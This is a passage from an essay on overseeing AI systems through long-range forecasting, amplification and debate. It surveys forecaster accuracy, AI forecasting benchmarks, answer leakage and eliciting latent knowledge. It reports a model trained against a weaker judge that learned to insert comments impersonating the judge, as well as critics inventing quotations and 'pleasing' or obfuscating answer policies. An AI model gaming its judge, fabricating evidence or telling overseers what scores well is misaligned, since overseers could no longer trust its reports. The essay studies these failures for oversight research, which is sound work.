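Judging by forecast does not require an overseer to ignore goals that nobody can measure. People act on forecasts about such goals all the time. A mother decides not to read her daughter's diary because she expects that doing so would damage the girl's trust. A supervisor steers a student away from a fashionable topic, expecting it to teach the student little. Neither has data on trust or learning, but both are probably right. An amplified overseer could make many such forecasts, and make them more carefully.

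Firms also protect goals that they cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees will look after a store's long-term value despite strong short-term incentives because they own that value. A salaried manager might neglect it to chase a bonus, so the company keeps short-term incentives weak.

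Manheim recommends combining metrics with human judgement, which he calls a soft metric, and adding even crude measures of whatever the main metric leaves out. People quickly exhaust the easy gains on the measured parts, so a rough or obviously biased measure of the rest can help a great deal. Similarly, in the table, raising the weight on $y$ from 0 to 0.1 increases true value from 4.25 to 5.17.

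But forecasts cannot help much with a goal nobody has made clear. A committee whose members want different things may have no coherent goal to forecast. Manheim suggests structured discussion and compromise. An amplified overseer could help with these, but the people involved would still have to settle what they want.

### Doubts about the original worry

Whether forecasting brings back the bias towards measurable goals matters less if that bias was never a serious danger. Christiano's story of institutions that gradually stop serving their purpose has drawn several objections.

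One reason to worry less is that people usually notice when a formal objective misses the point. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for solving optimisation problems, once used an early IBM computer to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list, the computer prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet. Those who still worry reply that Dantzig could ignore the computer, and that there is no precedent for AI systems running most of an economy. Long-run failures can also be harder to notice than 500 gallons of vinegar, because a field that has slowly stopped asking good questions looks normal from one year to the next.

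Another objection is that the pressure towards what is easy to measure may be weak. Politicians pursue even GDP half-heartedly, large companies have money to spare, and economic growth depends on innovation, which is hard to measure. The objection adds that a system clever enough to hide a police force's failures from the public should also be clever enough to follow a vague instruction. Christiano agreed that this last point was central and that his essay had passed over it. He replied that the system would understand the instruction, but that training gives little reason to expect it to aim for what the instructor meant, because a system that aims for whatever the instructor would rate highly will do at least as well in training. He put the chance that serious effort would produce a system with the intended aims between a quarter and three quarters.

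Critics also expect checks after deployment to help. Thousands of people could spend years studying what a widely used system does, using measurements that were not part of its training and that it never learned to game. Christiano expects developers to train systems to do well on such checks, which would make the checks less different from training scores. He adds that a more expensive check is still the same kind of thing as a training score, and not the kind of thing people really want. The critics are more convincing about treatments, where drug approvals will test the forecasts, but not about better questions.

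Christiano's story is also vague about why people could not correct course later. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests reasons that include competition that punishes anyone who gives up the AI systems, lobbying by those who profit from them, and honest disagreement about whether things are getting worse. Such disagreement applies directly to scoring by forecast. If recorded results keep improving and the rest is a matter of opinion, an overseer's critics have little evidence to cite.

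Shah made a fair objection to Clarke's example of predictive policing. If the algorithm is biased but brings less crime at lower cost, while human officers bring more crime and biases of their own, it isn't obvious which people would choose after thinking it over. Clarke accepted the point but warned that choosing the algorithm might entrench it. The comparison with human judges also matters for forecasting, because any careful grant officer discounts weak evidence, with or without AI. But a system trained on such judgments responds to the discount far more consistently than a few hundred applicants would.

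### From measurable to forecastable

A goal can be easy to measure and hard to forecast. Statisticians publish GDP every quarter, but nobody can say with much confidence how a small tax change this year will affect it in fifteen years, partly because each country has at most a few hundred GDP figures to learn from. It is easier to predict that jailing an editor will make other editors more cautious, even though nobody records how many stories newspapers drop out of fear. An overseer that scores by forecast can give this effect its full weight, whereas a system trained on recorded results would ignore it.

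To that extent, forecasting does replace one bias with another, but the new one is easier to defend because it makes sense to give less weight to effects that nobody can predict when choosing between two policies. The bias is a problem for goals like the funder's goal of better questions, where work makes a predictable difference but the overseer has no good way to learn how much. Most knowledge about what works comes from recorded outcomes, so such goals will often be the same ones that were hard to measure.

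The old bias therefore survives to the extent that the overseer has to rely on early signs instead of understanding the work. In the reworked example, half the right understanding was enough to remove most of the loss, but only because the system did real work rather than imitating it. How well an overseer can come to understand outcomes that nobody records is an open question. The track records of long-range forecasters are only indirect evidence, because they cover questions that someone could later answer.

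## How accurate are forecasts of outcomes years away?

Good forecasters can predict some slow-moving facts, such as which countries will acquire nuclear weapons, 10 to 25 years ahead. They are much worse at predicting what a particular action will change after five or ten years, which is what an overseer has to do. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

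### The Brier score

Most of this evidence uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If $f$ is the probability that a forecaster gave, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

$$\text{Brier score} = (f-x)^2$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of many events, and 80% of them happen, which makes the forecasts well calibrated. Each event that happens costs $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and each one that doesn't costs $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the average is

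$$0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$$

Someone who guesses 50% every time, as if flipping a coin, always scores 0.25.

More generally, if the true probability of an event is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

Only the second part is the forecaster's own mistake, as in the earlier split of an overseer's error. It is zero only when $f = p$, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

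A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 2 countries in 100 change their borders, someone who always predicts no change scores 0.02 without knowing anything about borders. A fairer test compares the forecaster with someone who always predicts the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens.

### Bombs and borders, 5 to 25 years ahead

Few people have written down long-range forecasts that anyone can score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if people stop measuring the variable reliably before the forecast comes due.

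A rare exception is a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

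| Question and horizon | Cases that changed | Forecasters' Brier score | Base rate for every case | "No change" for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
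| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rates from what later happened, which makes them hard to beat. The forecasters still beat them at 25 years, by roughly 30% on nuclear weapons and 10% on borders. The nuclear forecasts were about as informative as a test that is right 77% of the time, and the border forecasts were about as informative as one that is right about two-thirds of the time. The funder's laboratory test, which was right 70% of the time, falls between the two.

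Expertise helped on only one topic, nuclear proliferation. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. One of the 1997 forecasters wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others.

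Forecasters were especially good at ranking cases, which is what an overseer needs to do when choosing between actions. A follow-up analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that 25-year forecasts of which countries would go nuclear reached an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. AUC is the probability that a country that went nuclear had received a higher forecast than one that didn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

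These results probably overstate the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters a chance, and describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. Only three countries became nuclear powers, so the 25-year score depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea. One different event could also have reversed the ranking of forecasters. The specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

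Economic statistics allow a larger test, because long records exist for many countries. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West ran six statistical models on 136 annual data series, such as the record of one variable in one country. Each model used only the past values of the series it was predicting. The forecasts could be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead but not 50. Calibration is a modest standard, though, because a model can meet it at 25 years by giving a very wide range.

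Halperin and Mazlish found a different fault in people's economic forecasts. In average survey expectations from 89 countries, forecasters revised their forecasts too little when looking up to a year ahead and too much when looking two or more years ahead. At every horizon, unusually high or low forecasts were too extreme. An officer who raises a forecast for year fifteen because of a promising first-month result may be overreacting in the same way.

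### Surprises within three years

Faster-moving subjects are harder to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers, all with horizons of up to about three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50,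 but the actual cost was $7.50.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving variables. An overseer could use both rules without amplification.

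### Forecasting what an action will change

Most of these questions are about the state of the world. In Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, the economist David Rhys Bernard distinguishes such state forecasts from impact forecasts, which predict the difference an action makes. The programme officer needs impact forecasts, because a forecast that malaria deaths will fall by a third over fifteen years may be excellent and still give no information about whether a particular grant will contribute.

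Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger tested impact forecasts on seven randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a programme, so the difference between the groups shows what the programme did. The forecasters saw only the early results, typically from about two years in, and predicted the results after five to ten years. The trials were already running, so the researchers could score the forecasts soon afterwards, even though the forecasters were predicting several years ahead.

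The study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics beat lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks, and all the groups were overconfident. Experienced forecasters did about as well as academics when scored on their single best guess, but better when scored on the whole range of effects they thought likely, so they seem to have been better at judging how wrong they might be. The researchers also gave some randomly chosen participants extra information about the programme, the local setting or good forecasting practice, but none of it measurably improved accuracy.

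Shorter-range impact forecasts look more accurate. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt examined 66 research projects whose findings people had predicted on a forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024. The results arrived within a few years. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. If forecasters overestimate every programme by about the same proportion, an overseer can still use their forecasts to choose between programmes.

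Statistical predictions of long-run effects also tend to be too low. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, found this when they compared predictions based on early outcomes with the actual results of nine long-run trials. A funder relying on such predictions would undervalue programmes whose benefits grow with time.

### AI forecasters

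AI forecasting has improved quickly. In a 2023 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, GPT-4 did no better than someone who answered 50% to every question. Two regular comparisons have tracked progress since then.

Half of the questions on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the other half from databases of prices, conflicts, economic statistics and so on. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.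 Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

Metaculus compares teams of AI systems, which it calls bots, with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports bot scores of −20.03 in spring 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer round.

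Metaculus's results also show that adding forecasters doesn't always help. The ten best bots together scored −0.26 in the summer, but all 274 together scored −12.08. Combining forecasts cancels out independent mistakes but also adds the mistakes of weaker bots.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raised several objections to the ForecastBench comparison. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the test compares people and AI systems on different questions and relies on a statistical adjustment to make the scores comparable. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that because AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four DeepMind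 models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March, but only one did in April, as more questions resolved.

The objection about chance is reasonable, since even large differences in skill can take many questions to detect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a clearly noisier forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. But people and bots also performed almost equally well in the Metaculus comparison, where both answered the same questions.

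Market questions have a further weakness as a test of independent forecasting, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than the price they received. After adjusting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten it. A system could therefore do well by copying the price with small changes. An overseer scoring a fifteen-year grant usually has no market price to rely on.

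The biggest limitation of these forecasting tests for long-run evaluation is their short horizon. ForecastBench publishes preliminary rankings about 10 days after a system enters and adds it to the main ranking after 50 days. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, and all of them resolved between January and May. A typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, but that took only seven months, and founders who lost money are less likely to talk about it.

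Nobody can yet score a large language model's ten-year forecasts by waiting for the outcomes, because no such model existed ten years ago. The results show that an AI assistant can gather and weigh evidence about as well as the best people when forecasting a few months ahead. For horizons of several years, the best evidence on accuracy still comes from human forecasters and statistical models.

### Training on resolved questions

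A forecasting model can learn directly from outcomes. The trainer collects questions whose answers are now known, such as whether a company filed for a stock market listing by March. The model gives a probability using only information from before the answer was known. The trainer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule and adjusts the model to improve its score. Under such a rule, the model does best on average by reporting its honest estimate, so nobody needs to judge its reasoning.

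*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, describes several models trained to forecast. Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B reached a Brier score of 0.179 on held-out Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model that had only been prompted (lower is better). The forecasting company Mantic used reinforcement learning to raise an open 120-billion-parameter model's score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), level with Gemini 3 Pro.

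Training on outcomes works for short-range forecasts. However, none of the smaller open models that the review covers matched the best frontier models of the time, and some of the evidence comes from private tests on past questions. Foresight-32B ranked first on a live sports benchmark, but sports results are usually known within days.

Training on fifteen-year forecasts is much harder, even with unlimited computing power. A fifteen-year forecast that can be checked in 2026 has to start from 2011 and use no information about later events. Training a model only on text from before 2011 would meet this condition but leave far less text to train on.

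Long-range questions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, since every question that runs from 2011 to 2026 covers the same pandemic and the same wars. Suppose there are $n$ questions, and the scores on any two have a correlation of $r$. The average score is then only as reliable as one from this many independent questions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the errors on 10,000 forecasting questions have a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the questions provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the AI progress that happened on four benchmarks. These were hardly four independent errors, because people who expected slow progress on one benchmark probably expected it on the others. Shorter horizons give a trainer more separate periods to learn from. Forty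 years of records contain forty separate one-year periods but fewer than three separate fifteen-year periods.

### When the answer leaks into the test

Testing a forecaster on past events, called backtesting, works well for simple statistical models. If Lunsford and West fit a model to data up to 1970, the model contains no information about what happened in 1995. But the training data of a language model trained in 2026 may include thousands of documents about 1995, so a good "forecast" of that year may only be recall.

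Telling a model to ignore an outcome it knows doesn't prevent that knowledge from affecting its forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend they didn't know the answers. The knowledge can affect a forecast even when the model doesn't mention the outcome, for example by making the right scenario seem more natural.

A model with no knowledge of the outcome can still find it by searching the web. Search engines sometimes give the wrong date for an article, and a page first published in March may include a paragraph that someone added in June. The developers of a system called AIA Forecaster found such leaks in 1.65% of its search results. That sounds small, but a system may read dozens of results for each question. If it reads 50, and leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one is

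$$1 - (1-0.0165)^{50} \approx 0.56$$

In practice leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share would be lower, and not every leak gives away the answer.

A few leaked answers can change the result of a close comparison. AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). A system as good as the superforecasters would also score about 0.108 if it saw the answers to 3% of typical questions. The developers also ran a live test on 64 questions whose answers nobody knew, but said this was too few to tell their system apart from the market consensus.

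Another team reported that its system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. That score includes a statistical correction to the system's probabilities. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999. Researchers who tested the system on a different set of questions did not find the same advantage.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Someone writing questions about 2019 today is more likely to ask whether a new virus would spread worldwide than someone writing in 2019 would have been. A model can learn that surprising events in such a list tend to have happened.

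Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing outcomes that became public only after the model's training ended. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) starts with 100 candidate studies with publicly registered plans and keeps 39, partly based on when their results first became available. The model is given the registered plans, which describe what the researchers intended to measure but not what they found. But such a test covers only the time since the model's training ended, so for recent models it provides little evidence about long-range forecasts.

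### Scoring a forecast before the outcome

So far, the 2022 tournament offers no support for the most obvious way to judge a fifteen-year forecast early, which is to trust people with good short-range records. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks up to 2100, so the best short-range forecasters didn't favour any particular position. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, because nobody yet knows which of the long-range views were right. The next group of answers is due in 2030.

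A consistency check tests whether a set of forecasts can all be right. If an officer gives a drug a 30% chance of approval within ten years and a 25% chance within fifteen, at least one forecast must be wrong, because approval within ten years is also approval within fifteen. Replacing both with 27.5% improves the total Brier score whatever happens. But if the drug is never approved, or is approved within ten years, the total improves by only 0.00125, so removing a contradiction can leave forecasts almost as wrong as before.

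Tetlock and colleagues used a more demanding check. If the chance of an event in each five-year period is $f$, and the periods are independent, its chance over $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives a country a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within twenty-five. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures and were also the most accurate, which suggests that consistency can be a sign of skill. But a good forecaster can also depart from those figures, because the risk may change. A specialist might reasonably expect a crisis to pass within five years.

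Another approach is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 2022 tournament, which used this method for questions that will take decades to resolve. Forecasters who have to predict a careful group's judgement have a reason to look for the evidence the group will find. The method can expose careless answers, random errors, and cases where one forecaster has missed something the others know. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related method, a market that pays most participants according to the forecast of a later participant, who has more information from seeing the earlier forecasts.

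Scoring forecasters by how closely they match the group penalizes anyone who is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose one superforecaster in 2022 had given AI a 40% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and another had given it 2%. Measured against the group's 2.3%, the first forecast would have had a squared error of 0.14 and the second almost none. After AI systems won gold, the first forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.36 and the second's 0.96. Paying people to match the group would have rewarded the worse forecast and given the first forecaster a reason to hide the better one.

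An amplified overseer made of copies of one model is especially prone to this problem. The copies learned from the same data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes and to be good at predicting one another. Consistency checks don't help if the shared mistake is consistent. The officer who believed that 14% of risky grants succeed, when the true figure was 20%, would also say that 86% fail. If all of the officer's assistants believed the same, they would agree with the officer, and the officer's forecasts would pass both checks.

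## Can more reasoning make up for missing observations?

More reasoning can bring a weak judge closer to the best forecast that today's information allows, but it cannot supply observations that nobody has made. The judge may still fall short of that forecast, because an AI system may learn patterns from data that the judge cannot reconstruct by argument. In experiments, help from AI systems has improved people's judgement on questions that already had answers, but discussion between different AI models has improved forecasts only slightly.

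### Reasoning as a short-term task

Christiano's plan for getting past human-level judgement is to supervise short stretches of reasoning and then run many more of them. This relies on a person being able to supervise the reasoning behind a fifteen-year forecast, even though nobody can supervise the forecast by waiting for the result.

Suppose the programme officer wants to know how likely it is that a grant for a new malaria drug will lead to a treatment in use by year fifteen. The assistants split this into whether the drug wins approval, whether health ministries then buy it, and whether the parasite stays vulnerable to it. They split the approval question further, into whether the compound cleared the parasite in mice at a dose people could tolerate, and how many compounds in the funder's archive that reached this stage later won approval. The officer can already check the answers to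 these last two questions against documents.

Other questions can only be answered with a guess, however finely anyone splits them. The assistants can replace "Will ministries buy the drug?" with "How quickly did ministries buy the last three malaria drugs?", which has an answer. But somebody still has to estimate how much the next decade will resemble the last one, and the officer can only judge whether that estimate is reasonable.

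If the archive suggests a 20% chance of approval, and the officer puts the other two chances at 50% and 60%, the forecast is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.06$$

Better reasoning would correct a miscount in the archive. But suppose a group of donors has privately agreed to pay for new malaria drugs, so the chance of purchase is really 80%. The forecast should then be 9.6%, but no amount of work on the archive would reveal the donors' agreement.

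Longer reasoning also creates more chances for mistakes. If a conclusion depends on 10,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is about 1 in 22,000. The assistants therefore need several lines of evidence for the same conclusion, so that one wrong step doesn't invalidate it.

One reader asked Christiano why ordinary human judgement wouldn't be good enough. He replied that the hard part of judging "what is good" is understanding whether people in a given situation really have adequate control and know what is going on, not the moral part. He agreed that human-level reasoning would be fine if nobody were building systems that reason better.

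### Patterns without an argument

An overseer can have all the relevant data and still fail to extract what the system has learned from it. In a discussion of this problem with Christiano, a commenter suggested that the overseer could give a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand, or ask the system to attach an explanation.

Christiano answered with the example of an action that produces good results in practice, for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer that approves only what it understands would not allow it. Amplification might eventually make the overseer strong enough to find the reasons, but by then the system would also be more capable and could find new actions that work for even more obscure reasons.

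The commenter then asked why the overseer couldn't look at the record, see that the action works, and approve it. Christiano agreed that the overseer can study the same data, but doubted anyone could guarantee that the overseer's explicit procedure would capture everything training had built into the system. He also thought nobody can do without reasoning of the form "actions like this have worked before", although it carries a risk, because a network defence that merely hides attacks from the detector will have an excellent record.

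The funder's archive illustrates how large this gap could be. Suppose that a thousand small details of a proposal, such as the order of its budget lines or the age of the papers it cites, each point to the right outcome 52% of the time. No officer would reject a grant because of any one of them. But if the details are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and a system trained on enough old grants could learn to use it. An officer who relies on a laboratory test that is right 70% of the time has an average squared error of 0.84 on the scale used earlier, while the system could reach 0.36. Real details are not fully independent, so the true gap would be smaller.

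Christiano uses the term informed oversight for the ability to find out everything the system knows about how good a proposed action is. The officer lacks this ability. Christiano's example is a system that has to produce original art. The overseer may be unable to tell an original painting from a copy without knowing which paintings the system drew on. If the system looked them up, the overseer can check the log, but if training stored them in the system's weights, there may be no record to check.

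An officer who ignores the thousand details also falls short of Christiano's standard that a reward should capture the overseer's preferences "for all that the agent can tell", because the system can predict which of two equally scored grants will do better. The standard doesn't require perfect forecasts, but it gets harder to meet as the system learns more, even if the officer's forecasts stay just as accurate.

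### Facts that nobody can check

The officer could try to use the pattern by asking a copy of the system whether the grant will succeed. That helps only if the copy's answer reflects what it has learned. In 2020 Christiano described this as a problem of inaccessible information. Roughly, information is accessible if someone can check it, even once during training, or if the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly would also report that information correctly. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because someone can check the prediction once she speaks, but her thoughts may not be, even if a model has to represent them to predict her words.

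Long-range forecasts fall between these cases. Nobody can check a prediction about year fifteen during training, so it is accessible only if skill carries over from shorter horizons. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year well. Christiano called this transfer "kind of dicey" and said he did not know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

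Training a system to answer uncheckable questions can produce either an honest policy, which reports the system's best estimate, or a pleasing policy, which gives whichever answer it predicts will score highest. The two give the same answers to questions the officer can check. But if the question is whether ministries will buy the drug, the honest policy might report 30%, while the pleasing one gives whatever figure and story the officer finds most convincing. The scores cannot favour the honest policy, and Christiano suspected that the pleasing one might be simpler to learn. A system that understands its own training well already has what it needs to please, but to report honestly it must also learn to turn its internal estimates into words.

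*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the same problem with cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and a planner picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may have represented the tampering in order to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't reveal it. Similarly, a system that predicts grantees' progress reports could have learned which reports are unreliable.

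Christiano listed possible responses, such as using an earlier version of a model to check the next one, but had no clear solution. He did not think it very plausible that amplification or debate would be enough on its own, because some of what the systems had learned would never come out in the arguments.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is closely related to amplification, and much of the recent experimental work on assisted judges uses it. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and the verdict determines their reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that submits a large software change. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library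 the company has installed. The judge can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code. Similarly, a critic of the malaria grant might point out that the mouse study had no control group.

The early theory was encouraging. A judge limited to P, the problems a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that this work generally assumes an answer comes with some means of certifying it, and argues that the theory should centre on learning instead. There is no such means of certifying a fifteen-year forecast on the day the officer scores it.

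The experiments make a similar assumption, since the researchers know the right answer even though the judge doesn't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

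The gain is real, but a typical judge was still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. Voting helped, and when groups of judges weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less reliably, as debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Training puts a judge under much more pressure than a single debate does. One commenter had warned Christiano that training might find flaws in an overseer even if no system intended to attack it, because whatever triggers a flaw earns a high reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that supplied its reward, and used the correct answers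 only to measure progress. Without a critic, the trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of cases, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Stability matters in grant-making, where nobody could see the peak and stop training there. But the critics learned to exploit the judge. When they could write at any length, they quickly won almost every case, and the method worked only when they were limited to 150 words or fewer. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether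 the method transfers to domains without checkable answers.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles to find out when a critic is useful. In three of five pairings, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis, since they rest on five pairings. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

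Both conditions can hold for parts of the malaria forecast. A critic may well read a mouse study better than the officer, and the officer can then check the page the critic cites. But the critic may have no better information than the officer about what ministries will buy, and the officer has nothing to check. Debate should therefore improve the estimate of approval more than the estimate of purchases.

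### Arguments with no findable mistake

A debate can also fail on a question that has a definite answer, if the critic cannot find the faulty step. Beth Barnes reported this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, and both sides can be sure that the argument contains a mistake without being able to locate it.

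Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with a very large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic picks a range, the debater divides it into ten more, and so on. Unless the critic happens to follow a range that contains a factor, the debate ends at a true statement and the dishonest debater wins. The officer might face something similar in a long case for the malaria drug. The archive might show that the conclusion is far too optimistic, but the assistants might be unable to name the step that went wrong.

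Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the step. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and bets that it is too high or too low.

Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

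$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

A prover that can't locate the false claim earns nothing on average from hiding it. The theorem extends this to longer debates and shows that an estimator can hold its own with an amount of computation comparable to the prover's, as long as each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable. If each smaller claim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

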